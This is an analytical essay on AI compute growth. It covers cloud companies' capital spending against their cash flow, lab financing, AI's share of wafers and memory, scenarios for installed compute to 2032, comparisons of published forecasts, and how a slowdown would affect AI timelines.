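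The companies used to pay for data centers easily from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted growth trends to capex and operating cash flow at the four companies and Oracle, using quarterly data from the release of GPT-4 in early 2023 through the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If these trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date moved that estimate by up to one quarter in either direction.

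Capex overtook operating cash flow, and at two companies it did so much earlier than expected. The table shows free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex), which is negative when capex is larger.

| Company | When Epoch's trends crossed | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
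| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Together the four companies spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. Oracle was already doing the same before June. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending overtook operating cash flow for all five companies in the second quarter, so the date Epoch forecast was either right or slightly late.

Some of the third-quarter shortfall was temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and bought inventory for TPU systems that it sells to customers. Amazon usually collects a lot of cash at the end of the year, so the total could briefly turn positive again. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

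Capex has also grown by taking a larger share of operating cash flow. If that share reached 100% in the third quarter of 2026, growth rates of 70% a year for capex and 23% for operating cash flow imply that it was 72% a year earlier and 38% three years earlier. Companies that relied only on their own cash would now have to cut capex growth to 23% a year, to match the growth of their cash flow.

### Borrowing and selling shares

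Companies have to spend their savings, borrow or sell shares to keep capex growing faster than cash flow. Between 2025 and 2027, the five companies' yearly capex is set to rise by about $534 billion and their operating cash flow by only about $340 billion, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). S&P doesn't expect the large cloud companies' cash flow after capex to recover until 2029.

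Alphabet has already raised about $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Meta also has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it is in no immediate trouble.

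AI labs have much less cash, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for them either. Its main evidence is that investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's TPU systems and data centers, although Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the expansion in November 2025.

In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has promised to cover up to a reported $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion carries 8.5%, partly because it lacks Broadcom's backing and is repaid last.

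The deals show that lenders will finance a young company on a large scale, but mostly when a stronger company shares the risk. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028 in a similar way. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take about $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion, it would be responsible for up to $580 billion, less whatever the labs had already repaid. So most later loans will probably have to depend on the labs' own credit. Epoch argues that this credit is improving quickly, since Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026.

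Lenders and shareholders have far more money than the cloud companies generate in yearly cash flow, but unlike wafer capacity, their willingness to provide it can disappear in a day because of one disappointing report. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its October results, their largest one-day fall ever, and Meta's fell 7%.

### What 200 GW a year would cost

At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 200 GW a year that EUV tools could support in 2030 would cost $10 trillion. That is about 8% of the world's current yearly output of roughly $120 trillion. The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from housing to factories, so AI would take about a third of all investment. At New Carlisle's lower cost per gigawatt, the 200 GW would still cost more than $6 trillion.

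Spending on data centers, computing hardware and networks was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Worldwide, AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. The table shows how much it would reach in 2030 if it grew from $1 trillion in 2026 at different rates.

| Yearly growth in AI capex | AI capex in 2030 | Gigawatts it could buy |
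|---|---|---|
| 23% (as fast as operating cash flow) | $2.3 trillion | 46 |
| 40% | $3.8 trillion | 77 |
| 70% (the recent trend) | $8.4 trillion | 167 |
| 78% | $10 trillion | 200 |

Spending would have to grow faster than its recent trend for four more years to pay for all the chips that EUV tools could make. If the cloud companies' cash flow kept growing 23% a year, other sources would have to provide $6 trillion or more in 2030 alone. Funding would therefore probably run short before AI chip production could use every EUV tool.

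AI revenue could raise this limit. At $10 billion to $13 billion in yearly rent per gigawatt, the 200 GW of chips added in a single year would have to earn $2 trillion to $2.6 trillion a year, or 30 to 40 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. Such revenue is possible if AI can do a large part of the world's work, but investors would have to provide most of the money before knowing whether it can.

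Money is less likely to be the limit if chip production slows growth first. If the compute added each year grew by 44% a year, as in the central case for long-run chip output, and computing per dollar kept improving by 30% a year, spending would need to grow only about 11% a year. Higher chip and memory prices would require faster spending growth, but cash flow growing at 23% a year could probably still cover it.

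### Do longer lead times slow investment?

Investors might also slow their spending well before they run out of money. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in an essay for Epoch AI that compute growth would soon slow because large projects take longer to build.

Edelman and Ho's argument starts from uncertainty about returns. One economic model suggests that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, a result they call dubious. Making a lab's compute 1,000 times larger in one step would risk an enormous loss if the resulting models earned too little. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the new models earn, and then decide whether to continue. They can't see those earnings until someone has built the compute and used it to train and release a model, and building takes longer at larger scales.

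| What a lab has to do to get more compute | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 |

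Edelman and Ho estimated from these figures that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. They valued OpenAI's compute at just over $15 billion and estimated that it was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

Delays accumulate because investors have to wait for results at every step, so they can total about five years even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. Suppose each 2.2-fold increase takes a year plus the lead time added since the start. The first step then takes about two months longer than before, and the fifth about a year and a half longer. The delays add up to almost five years by the time the total reaches $1 trillion.

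The estimate depends heavily on how much lead time each tenfold increase adds. Edelman and Ho considered it plausible that each adds only four months, which would make the delay about 1.6 years.

Edelman and Ho also raised several objections to their own argument. Investors may not have to wait for a finished product if better benchmarks or scaling laws can predict what a model will earn. Developers can build faster, as xAI did when it completed Colossus in 122 days, and can apply for permits before they have funding. A government crash program could speed up construction, and robots or AI might eventually do so too. They still thought lead times would lengthen enough to cause a slowdown. They expected it to affect a lab's total compute first, since labs could keep making their training runs larger for another year or two by using a larger share of their compute for training.

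Spending in 2026 shows no sign of this slowdown. OpenAI planned to spend three times as much on compute as in 2025, well above the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from. The large cloud companies' capex grew faster in the third quarter than its 70% trend. In January, Wall Street expected them to spend about $485 billion on AI in 2026, but by July it expected about $730 billion.

The $1 trillion date now looks much too late. At $32 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost $60 billion to $95 billion to build, far more than the $15 billion in the forecast. Forecasters expected the company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. At the same cost per gigawatt, $1 trillion would pay for 20 to 31 GW. OpenAI would reach that range in 2028 if its capacity kept tripling every year, and by early 2029 even if it grew only 2.2-fold a year.

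This is partly because investors did not wait for results at each step. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Investors also saw revenue sooner than Edelman and Ho assumed. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew fivefold in the first five months of 2026.

Lead times have lengthened much as Edelman and Ho expected. Buyers of large turbines may have to wait until 2031, and the N3 factory that TSMC announced in October 2026 will not start production until 2028. These delays could therefore still affect AI compute later in the decade, when growth depends on factories that chipmakers have not yet started.

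The largest data centers may give an early sign of these limits. Epoch AI finds that their computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and their power capacity every ten months. The largest had about 1 GW in 2026, so one of about 4 GW would have to open by mid-2028 to stay on trend. The largest site that Epoch AI (2026) knows is planned for that date is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with about 2.3 GW, but a developer could still announce and build a larger one in time. According to SemiAnalysis, xAI had 200 MW of cooling at Colossus 2 six months after buying a warehouse there, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months for a similar amount.

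## When the remaining share runs out

AI's share of the world's advanced wafers and memory will probably stop rising between 2028 and 2031. The table applies the exhaustion formula to four layers of the supply chain. Growth in share is the growth in AI's use of a layer's output divided by the growth in that layer's total output.

| Layer | Share in 2026 | Practical ceiling | Yearly growth in share | Ceiling reached |
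|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest labs' share of AI compute | 46% | 70% | 1.2-fold | Early 2029 |
| AI's share of leading-edge logic wafers | 35% | 80% | 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold | Early 2028 to mid-2030 |
| AI's share of DRAM wafers | 30% | 60% | 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold | Early 2029 to mid-2030 |
| Capex as a share of large cloud companies' operating cash flow | 114% | 100% | 1.4-fold | Mid-2026 |

The cash flow of the large cloud companies ran out first. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about 14% more than their operations brought in. This shortfall resulted from a steady rise in capital spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, as Epoch had projected. But this limit is the easiest of the four to exceed, because companies can borrow or sell shares.

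Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updates You's estimates of the labs' compute at the end of 2025. It gives OpenAI 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.00 million and SpaceX 0.62 million. The total is 6.1 million, or 38% of the compute then in operation if installation takes one quarter, the typical lag according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The share is probably about 46% by the end of 2026, and it is still rising. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

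A ceiling of 70% leaves 30% for everyone else. The Europe 2031 compute forecast, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that Chinese companies have about 5% of the world's AI compute, measured in H100e. Meta's recommendation systems use roughly another 5%. Google's cloud customers and its own services use more than 10%, although some of that goes to Anthropic. The last 10% would have to serve every smaller developer and every business that runs its own models, so 70% is more likely too high than too low.

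The DRAM ceiling assumes that AI takes half of the wafers used for phones and PCs and about 40% of those used for ordinary servers and other products. Those shares may be too high. DRAM prices roughly quadrupled in 2026, yet phone shipments in the third quarter were only about a fifth lower than a year earlier, because most buyers would rather pay more than go without a phone. Many ordinary servers also do work for AI agents, so taking their memory would undo part of the benefit to AI.

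For logic, SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86% of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2027. If AI took the same share of all TSMC's leading-edge wafers and a fifth of other manufacturers', it would have about 80% of the world's leading-edge wafers. Phones, PCs, ordinary servers and some car chips would share the rest. In 2029 that would be around 1.5 million wafers, less than half of the roughly 3.4 million these products use in 2026. Some could move to 7 nm, and TSMC's preference for steady CPU orders would protect others. A ceiling of 80% is therefore fairly extreme, and AI's share could easily stop at 60%.

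### The logic calculation in full

The simplest version starts from Epoch AI's original estimate that AI chips used 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025. With a ceiling of 80%, the share can grow 6.7-fold. Suppose total output grows 14% a year, as SEMI forecast for advanced capacity in 2025, and AI's use of wafers doubles every year. AI's share then grows by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.14, or 1.75, and the time to the ceiling is

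T = ln(6.67) ÷ ln(1.75) = 3.4 years

If AI's use grows 2.5-fold a year instead, its share grows 2.19-fold a year and reaches the ceiling in 2.4 years. The 12% share is an average for 2025, so both periods are counted from the middle of that year. The share therefore reaches the ceiling in late 2027 at this faster rate and in late 2028 at the slower one.

Both versions contain two errors with opposite effects. AI's use of wafers has grown about 1.85-fold a year, which is slower than 2.5-fold or even twofold. Correcting this alone would extend the time to 3.9 years. But the 12% leaves out host processors and network chips. In the estimate for 2026, AI chips use about 1.0 million of the 1.8 million wafers that go into AI systems. If that proportion holds, AI chips will use only about 44% of the world's wafers when AI systems use 80%. Going from 12% to 44% at the slower rate takes 2.7 years,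 so they would reach that share in early 2028.

Starting from 2026 gives the same date. AI systems use about 35% of the wafers, so their share can grow 2.3-fold. If AI's use grows 1.85-fold a year and total output grows 14% a year, that takes 1.7 years from the middle of 2026. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Value in main calculation | Lower value | Years to ceiling | Higher value | Years to ceiling |
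|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share in 2026 | 35% | 31% | 2.0 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Ceiling | 80% | 60% | 1.1 | 90% | 2.0 |
| Yearly growth in total wafers | 14% | 10% | 1.6 | 25% | 2.1 |
| Yearly growth factor of AI's wafers | 1.85 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The date when the remaining share runs out depends far more on how fast AI's use of wafers grows than on any other input in the table. The other inputs move the date by a few months, but growth of 1.4-fold a year would delay it from early 2028 to mid-2030.

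Two forecasts suggest slower growth from 2027. SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will take 86% of TSMC's N3 wafers that year. If TSMC makes about 2.2 million of them, AI would get 1.9 million. Another 0.6 million wafers from the 5 nm family and N2 would bring AI's total to 2.5 million, or 42% of the roughly 6 million worldwide. That would be 1.4 times as many as AI used the year before. TSMC's own forecast for its AI accelerator business also implies growth of only about 1.4-fold a year through 2029.

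Memory supply allows slightly faster growth. HBM shipments should grow by 50% to 60% in 2027. A Rubin GPU has as much HBM and as many processor dies as a B300, so if AI's logic wafers grew much faster than HBM shipments, many of the resulting chips would have no memory. If AI's logic wafers grew 1.6-fold a year, AI would use 80% of logic wafers at the end of 2028.

Rising prices would delay the date further. Under the gradual version of the formula, AI's share would rise from 35% in 2026 to 47%, 59%, 70% and 79% over the next four years, even at the fast rate. AI would approach the ceiling in 2030 instead of 2028, but its gains would shrink from the first year.

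### Three scenarios to 2032

The scenarios below all start from the roughly 33 million H100e that chip companies should sell in 2026. Those sales would bring the total sold to 53 million, 2.65 times the total a year earlier. This is close to the 2.6-fold yearly growth in 8-bit compute reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026).

Output growth is also the same in each scenario. In 2027, total wafers grow by 14% and compute per wafer by 35%, as Rubin replaces older GPUs. From 2028, the two together raise compute output 1.44-fold a year, the central case for long-run chip output. AI's share of wafers rises from 35% to 80% in every scenario, reaching 80% in 2028 in the early scenario, 2029 in the middle one and 2031 in the late one. The table gives yearly growth factors for the compute added each year and for the installed base, without subtracting retired chips.

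| Year | Early: added | Early: installed | Middle: added | Middle: installed | Late: added | Late: installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2028 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2029 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2030 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2031 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2032 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

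In the early scenario, growth continues at the present 2.5-fold rate for one more year and then falls quickly. In the late scenario, growth drops sooner but stays near 1.7-fold until 2031. By the end of 2028, the world would have about 300 million H100e in the early scenario and 215 million in the late one.

The difference almost disappears by the end of 2032, when the installed base would be 2.1 billion H100e in the early scenario, 2.05 billion in the middle one and 1.9 billion in the late one. AI companies can multiply their share of wafers by 2.3 only once, so doing it early gives them the extra compute a few years sooner.

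The ceiling on AI's share has a more lasting effect than the date AI reaches it. If the share stopped at 50%, as it might if investors lost confidence around 2028, additions to AI compute in 2032 would be 37% smaller than in any of the three scenarios, though they would still grow 1.44-fold a year.

Forecasts for 2027 give some evidence of which scenario is most realistic. The next table is based on the assumptions that computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year and that HBM has to grow as fast as AI's logic wafers.

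| Growth in 2027 | Early | Middle | Late | Current forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's leading-edge wafers | 85% | 50% | 34% | About 40% |
| HBM | 85% | 50% | 34% | 50% to 60% |
| AI capital spending | 92% | 56% | 40% | 37% to 78% |

The early scenario needs more wafers, HBM and spending than anyone forecasts. The wafer and spending forecasts fall mostly between the middle and late scenarios, and the HBM forecast fits the middle one. AI's share of wafers will therefore most likely stop rising between 2029 and 2031, unless a lack of funding stops it sooner.

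In the middle scenario, data centers would add about 154 GW in 2030, counting whole facilities. This is 77% of the 200 GW that Patel's EUV tools could support, consistent with a share near 80%. The roughly 36 GW that the world is adding in 2026 costs about $1 trillion, or $28 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 154 GW would cost $4.3 trillion. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia systems can cost, it would be $7.7 trillion. To reach these totals, AI capital spending would have to grow by 44% to 67% a year for four years. The lower rate seems possible, but the higher one would require the recent growth of 70% a year to continue almost unchanged.

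### Why published forecasts disagree

Europe 2031 forecasts 373 GW of AI data centers in 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. According to an earlier draft, this figure is based on an estimate of 300 GW by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The draft extended that estimate by a year with a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens out. In the published version, yearly growth slows from 3.4-fold in the past to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of EUV tools.

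The forecast uses Patel's exposure counts to check the total. About 700 EUV tools by 2031 could make enough chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031. Half of that is 390 to 430 GW, so 373 GW seems to fit with a small margin.

The check is less strict than it appears. About 30 of the 373 GW existed before 2026, so the tools would have to support only 343 GW, or 39% to 44% of what they could make. The six-year total also doesn't show AI's share in the final year. Going from 300 to 373 GW means adding 73 GW in 2031, about a third of what all the EUV tools could support that year. AI chips may already use up to a third of EUV capacity in 2026, if Patel's figure for the United States is scaled up to the world. On that estimate, the forecast has AI ending the period with about the same share as it has now.

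The scenarios above give much higher totals than the Europe 2031 forecast. If power additions grow as fast as AI's wafers, AI data centers would reach about 590 GW in 2031 in the late scenario and 710 GW in the early one. Most of the gap comes from the 80% ceiling, which lets AI take wafers that the forecast leaves to other products. The forecast's logistic curve also matters, because it levels off at a fixed total, so additions eventually shrink toward zero. Running out of share wouldn't cause that, because factories would still expand. The forecast may still be closer to the truth if money runs short, but its EUV check can't establish that.

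The AI Futures Project has also lowered its estimate. Its April 2025 figure implied 435 GW by 2030, according to the Europe 2031 forecast, and the new estimate is almost a third lower. Yet compute has so far grown faster than the group expected in 2025. A forecaster could reasonably raise near-term estimates and lower long-term ones, because any share of chip production that AI takes in 2026 is no longer available for growth in 2029.

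Enverus, an energy research company, is far more cautious about how much AI will take from other chips. It expects AI's share of EUV exposures to rise from 20–25% in 2025 to only about 30% in 2030, with new tools providing most of the growth. Its base case has the industry making 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, within a range of 18 to 35 GW. These figures seem to count only the chips' own power, so the matching figure for whole data centers would be 50 to 60 GW. Even so, the base case looks too low, because the chips sold in 2026 should draw about 16 GW and production would have to grow by only 12% a year to reach 25 GW in 2030.

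Some forecasts can't be compared directly because they count different things. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) projects a 66-fold increase from 2.3 GW. That starting point is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, so the forecast must use a much narrower definition, and its growth rate describes only part of the market. The IEA forecasts electricity actually consumed rather than capacity.

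| Forecast | What it counts | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Average power used by AI-focused data centers in 2030 | 53 |
| Structure Research | Capacity of AI-focused data centers in 2030 | 150 |
| AI Futures Project, newer estimate | All AI data centers in 2030 | 300 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | All AI data centers in 2030 | 435 |
| Late, middle and early scenarios | All AI data centers in 2030 | 410, 490 and 530 |
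| Enverus | AI chips made in 2030 | 25 |
| Patel | Capacity that EUV tools could support in 2030, if AI used them all | 200 |

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also gives a different order of events, in which bottlenecks make very fast growth less likely in the near term, but new investment in chip factories and energy equipment could allow faster growth after 2030. Companies are expanding the supply of electricity and cleanrooms, so those could plausibly support faster growth. But AI could no longer add to its growth by taking chips from other users, so total chip output would have to grow much faster than EUV tools now seem to allow.

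Based on funding, the blog post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If it now grows about 3.5-fold a year, it would then grow 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, close to the central case's 1.44-fold. The post's timing depends on when investors stop increasing their spending, while the timing in the scenarios depends on when wafers and memory run short. The agreement on the later growth rate is partly a coincidence, but it makes the central case's rate a little more credible.

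Shortages of skilled workers could also limit growth. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that these shortages make a cumulative capacity above 10^36 operations unlikely by 2034. That limit hardly constrains any of these forecasts. The 2 billion H100e in the middle scenario could perform about 6 × 10^31 operations a year at 16-bit precision, so even several years of such growth would leave the total more than a thousand times below the limit.

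### How earlier forecasts have done

Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 is specific enough to check for accuracy. In the table, the 2025 outcomes are Epoch AI's estimates, and the 2026 outcomes assume that recent growth continues to the end of the year.

| | Forecast in April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compute added in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13 million |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
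| Compute added in 2026 | 25 million H100e | About 33 million |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 53 million |
| AI data center spending in 2026 | $600 billion | Nearly $1 trillion |
| Data center power at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| Data center power at the end of 2026 | 29 GW | About 66 GW |

Dean's forecast for compute was very accurate for 2025 and somewhat low for 2026. He forecast 100 million H100e for the end of 2027, which would also be low if additions grow as in any of the three scenarios, since these give totals between 113 and 135 million.

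His forecasts of cost and power were less accurate. He expected about $24,000 of spending for each H100e added in 2026, and the actual figure is closer to $30,000. Spending is therefore about a year ahead of his forecast, and so is power. Part of the gap in power arises because Epoch assumes that every chip draws its maximum power.

His forecast for the leading lab has also held up. He expected its compute to grow 3.4-fold a year from about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which implies 1.6 million at the end of 2025 and 5.3 million at the end of 2026. OpenAI had about 1.7 million in 2025 and should have nearly 7 million by the end of 2026.

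Dean's clearest mistake was to think that wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. He reasoned that AI chips would use no more than about 40% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity in 2027, even if their number doubled every year. His arithmetic was reasonable, and AI's share of all leading-edge wafers may well be near 40% in 2027. But N3, the process that mattered, ran short even though AI's average share across several processes was low.

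Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether scaling could continue through 2030 underestimated the supply of AI chips. Its main forecast limited AI chips to 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030. AI chips alone may already be close to that share, and AI systems as a whole are well past it. The study's low estimate for 2030 was 20 million H100e. Chip companies had sold that many by the end of 2025, though spiceoogway's *Supply Capacity Model* still uses the figure for its most constrained case.

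The worst forecast came from Omdia, a technology research firm. In August 2025 it expected sales of GPUs and other AI chips for data centers to rise from $207 billion in 2025 to only $286 billion in 2030, or about 7% a year. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026 was already equivalent to $385 billion a year. Some of that came from networking and gaming, but not enough to make the forecast accurate.

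Omdia expected AI's share of data center spending to peak in 2026, after which AI spending could no longer grow by taking a larger share. It looked only at the share of the existing budget and missed that cloud companies were about to make that budget much larger. Any forecast in which AI's share of wafers reaches a ceiling could be wrong for the same reason. If chipmakers expanded production as quickly as cloud companies have expanded their budgets, AI's share would matter much less. But a company can raise its budget in a quarter, while new fabs take years to build, so the wafer forecasts are less likely to be wrong in this way.

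### Has the slowdown already begun?

Juniewicz and You found that the growth of additions slowed sharply after 2023. A shortage of logic wafers can't explain this, because according to Dean, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023, and these lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. Growth more likely slowed because the surge of 2023 was hard to repeat.

Packaging probably contributed as well. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* gives Morgan Stanley's estimates of how many CoWoS wafers TSMC's customers would get each year.

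| Year | CoWoS wafers | Growth factor | Share of unnamed smaller customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 117,000 | | 17% |
| 2024 | 370,000 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 2025 | 670,000 | 1.8 | 3% |
| 2026 | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 2% |

The named customers, led by Nvidia, mostly make AI chips. Their combined share of packaging rose from about 83% to 97% in 2024, which left little room for further gains. Growth from taking a larger share of packaging therefore ended two years ago, though most of the growth until then had come from new lines.

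CoWoS capacity is growing more slowly, which could limit AI chip production in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected that capacity would reach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, or 1.3 to 1.5 times the level a year earlier. In 2025 additions of compute grew about 1.5 times as fast as CoWoS output, because each packaged wafer carried more computing power. If the same happened in 2026, additions would grow about 2.2-fold, slightly below the recent trend.

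Weak demand is unlikely to cause any further slowdown. Emberson and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Rising rents for old GPUs are consistent with this.

The evidence better supports a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia's reported sales did not yet include Rubin. Google's chips suggest what may follow. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because a larger share of them were newer models. One quarter can be misleading, but a supplier that had run out of wafers could not have increased its shipments this much.

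For now, a pause is the more likely explanation for any slowdown since 2024, at least for logic wafers. Sales in the first half of 2027 should settle much of the question, but growth in H100e alone would be a poor test because it also reflects improvements in each chip. By Patel's figures, a Rubin does about twice as much arithmetic as a B200. If half the GPUs Nvidia sold were Rubins and the rest Blackwells, the average computing power per GPU would be 50% higher than with Blackwells alone. Nvidia could then sell just 15% more GPUs than a year earlier, about as many as the growth in total wafers would allow, and its additions of compute would still rise 1.7-fold. For those additions to rise 2.5-fold, it would have to sell 67% more GPUs.

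The number of wafers that AI chips use is a better guide, and Epoch AI tracks it by quarter in its component data. If it keeps growing by 40% or more a year while total output grows by about 15%, AI is still gaining share. If the two rates converge while wafer prices and GPU rents continue to rise, AI has run out of wafers that other buyers will give up. If they converge while prices and rents fall, demand has weakened and AI is still some way below the largest share it could take. For memory, the figure to watch is HBM's share of DRAM wafers, which should be close to 30% at the end of 2027. If it stays near 22%, memory will have stopped AI's expansion well before logic did.

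## What the end of share capture means for AI timelines

Slower growth in compute delays AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on compute. If the labs' share of the world's AI chips keeps growing 1.2-fold a year until early 2029, a typical frontier lab's compute would grow about 2.8-fold in 2027 under the middle scenario, twofold in 2029 and 1.5-fold in 2032. AI models might then improve less than half as fast as before, or about three quarters as fast, depending mostly on whether developers can keep finding better algorithms without many more chips.

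### From compute to capability

Most quantitative forecasts combine hardware and algorithms into one number, called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

The multiplier is the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, and matching it with an earlier year's algorithms would have taken 10^27, the multiplier is 10. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute an ability requires, then works out when a developer will have that much. Because effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier, it is convenient to count growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Compute growth of 2.8-fold a year and algorithmic gains of 3.5-fold a year together raise effective compute by about one order of magnitude a year.

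Nobody knows how much effective compute a given breakthrough needs. Suppose the answer is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. The chance of the breakthrough in any year is then the number of orders of magnitude developers cover that year, divided by ten. The table applies this to the middle scenario, first with algorithmic progress slowing in proportion to compute growth, then with algorithms improving 3.5-fold every year regardless.

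| Year | Growth in a lab's compute | Chance if algorithmic progress slows too | Chance if algorithmic progress stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.8-fold | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2028 | 2.5-fold | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 2029 | 2.0-fold | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| 2030 | 1.7-fold | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| 2031 | 1.6-fold | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| 2032 | 1.5-fold | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| Total | | 39% | 50% |

The range of ten orders of magnitude is arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. If algorithmic progress slows too, almost two thirds of the chance of a breakthrough within six years falls in the first three. This is because the slowdown makes a breakthrough less likely in each later year, without making an early one any more likely.

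The end of share capture also delays anything that developers haven't reached by then. At the 2027 rate, five more orders of magnitude would take about five years. Once compute grows only 1.44-fold a year, they would take seven years if algorithmic progress continues at the same pace and 14 if it slows too.

### A forecast with a slowdown built in

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon, a measure of AI ability. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the agent completes half the time. The evaluation group METR introduced the measure and found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

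Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*C* is training compute, *A* is the algorithmic multiplier and *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. β sets how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. When *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*. If a lab also splits its research compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, the growth rates of *C* and *A*, the two parts of effective compute, are both proportional to that of the lab's total. If F is a power law, so is the growth rate of the time horizon. Cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would then halve the growth rate of both compute and the time horizon on a logarithmic scale.

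Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same, but training compute differs by up to several orders of magnitude. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate throughout. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba used the compute. This is fairly weak support, since there were only two families and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The gains also seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

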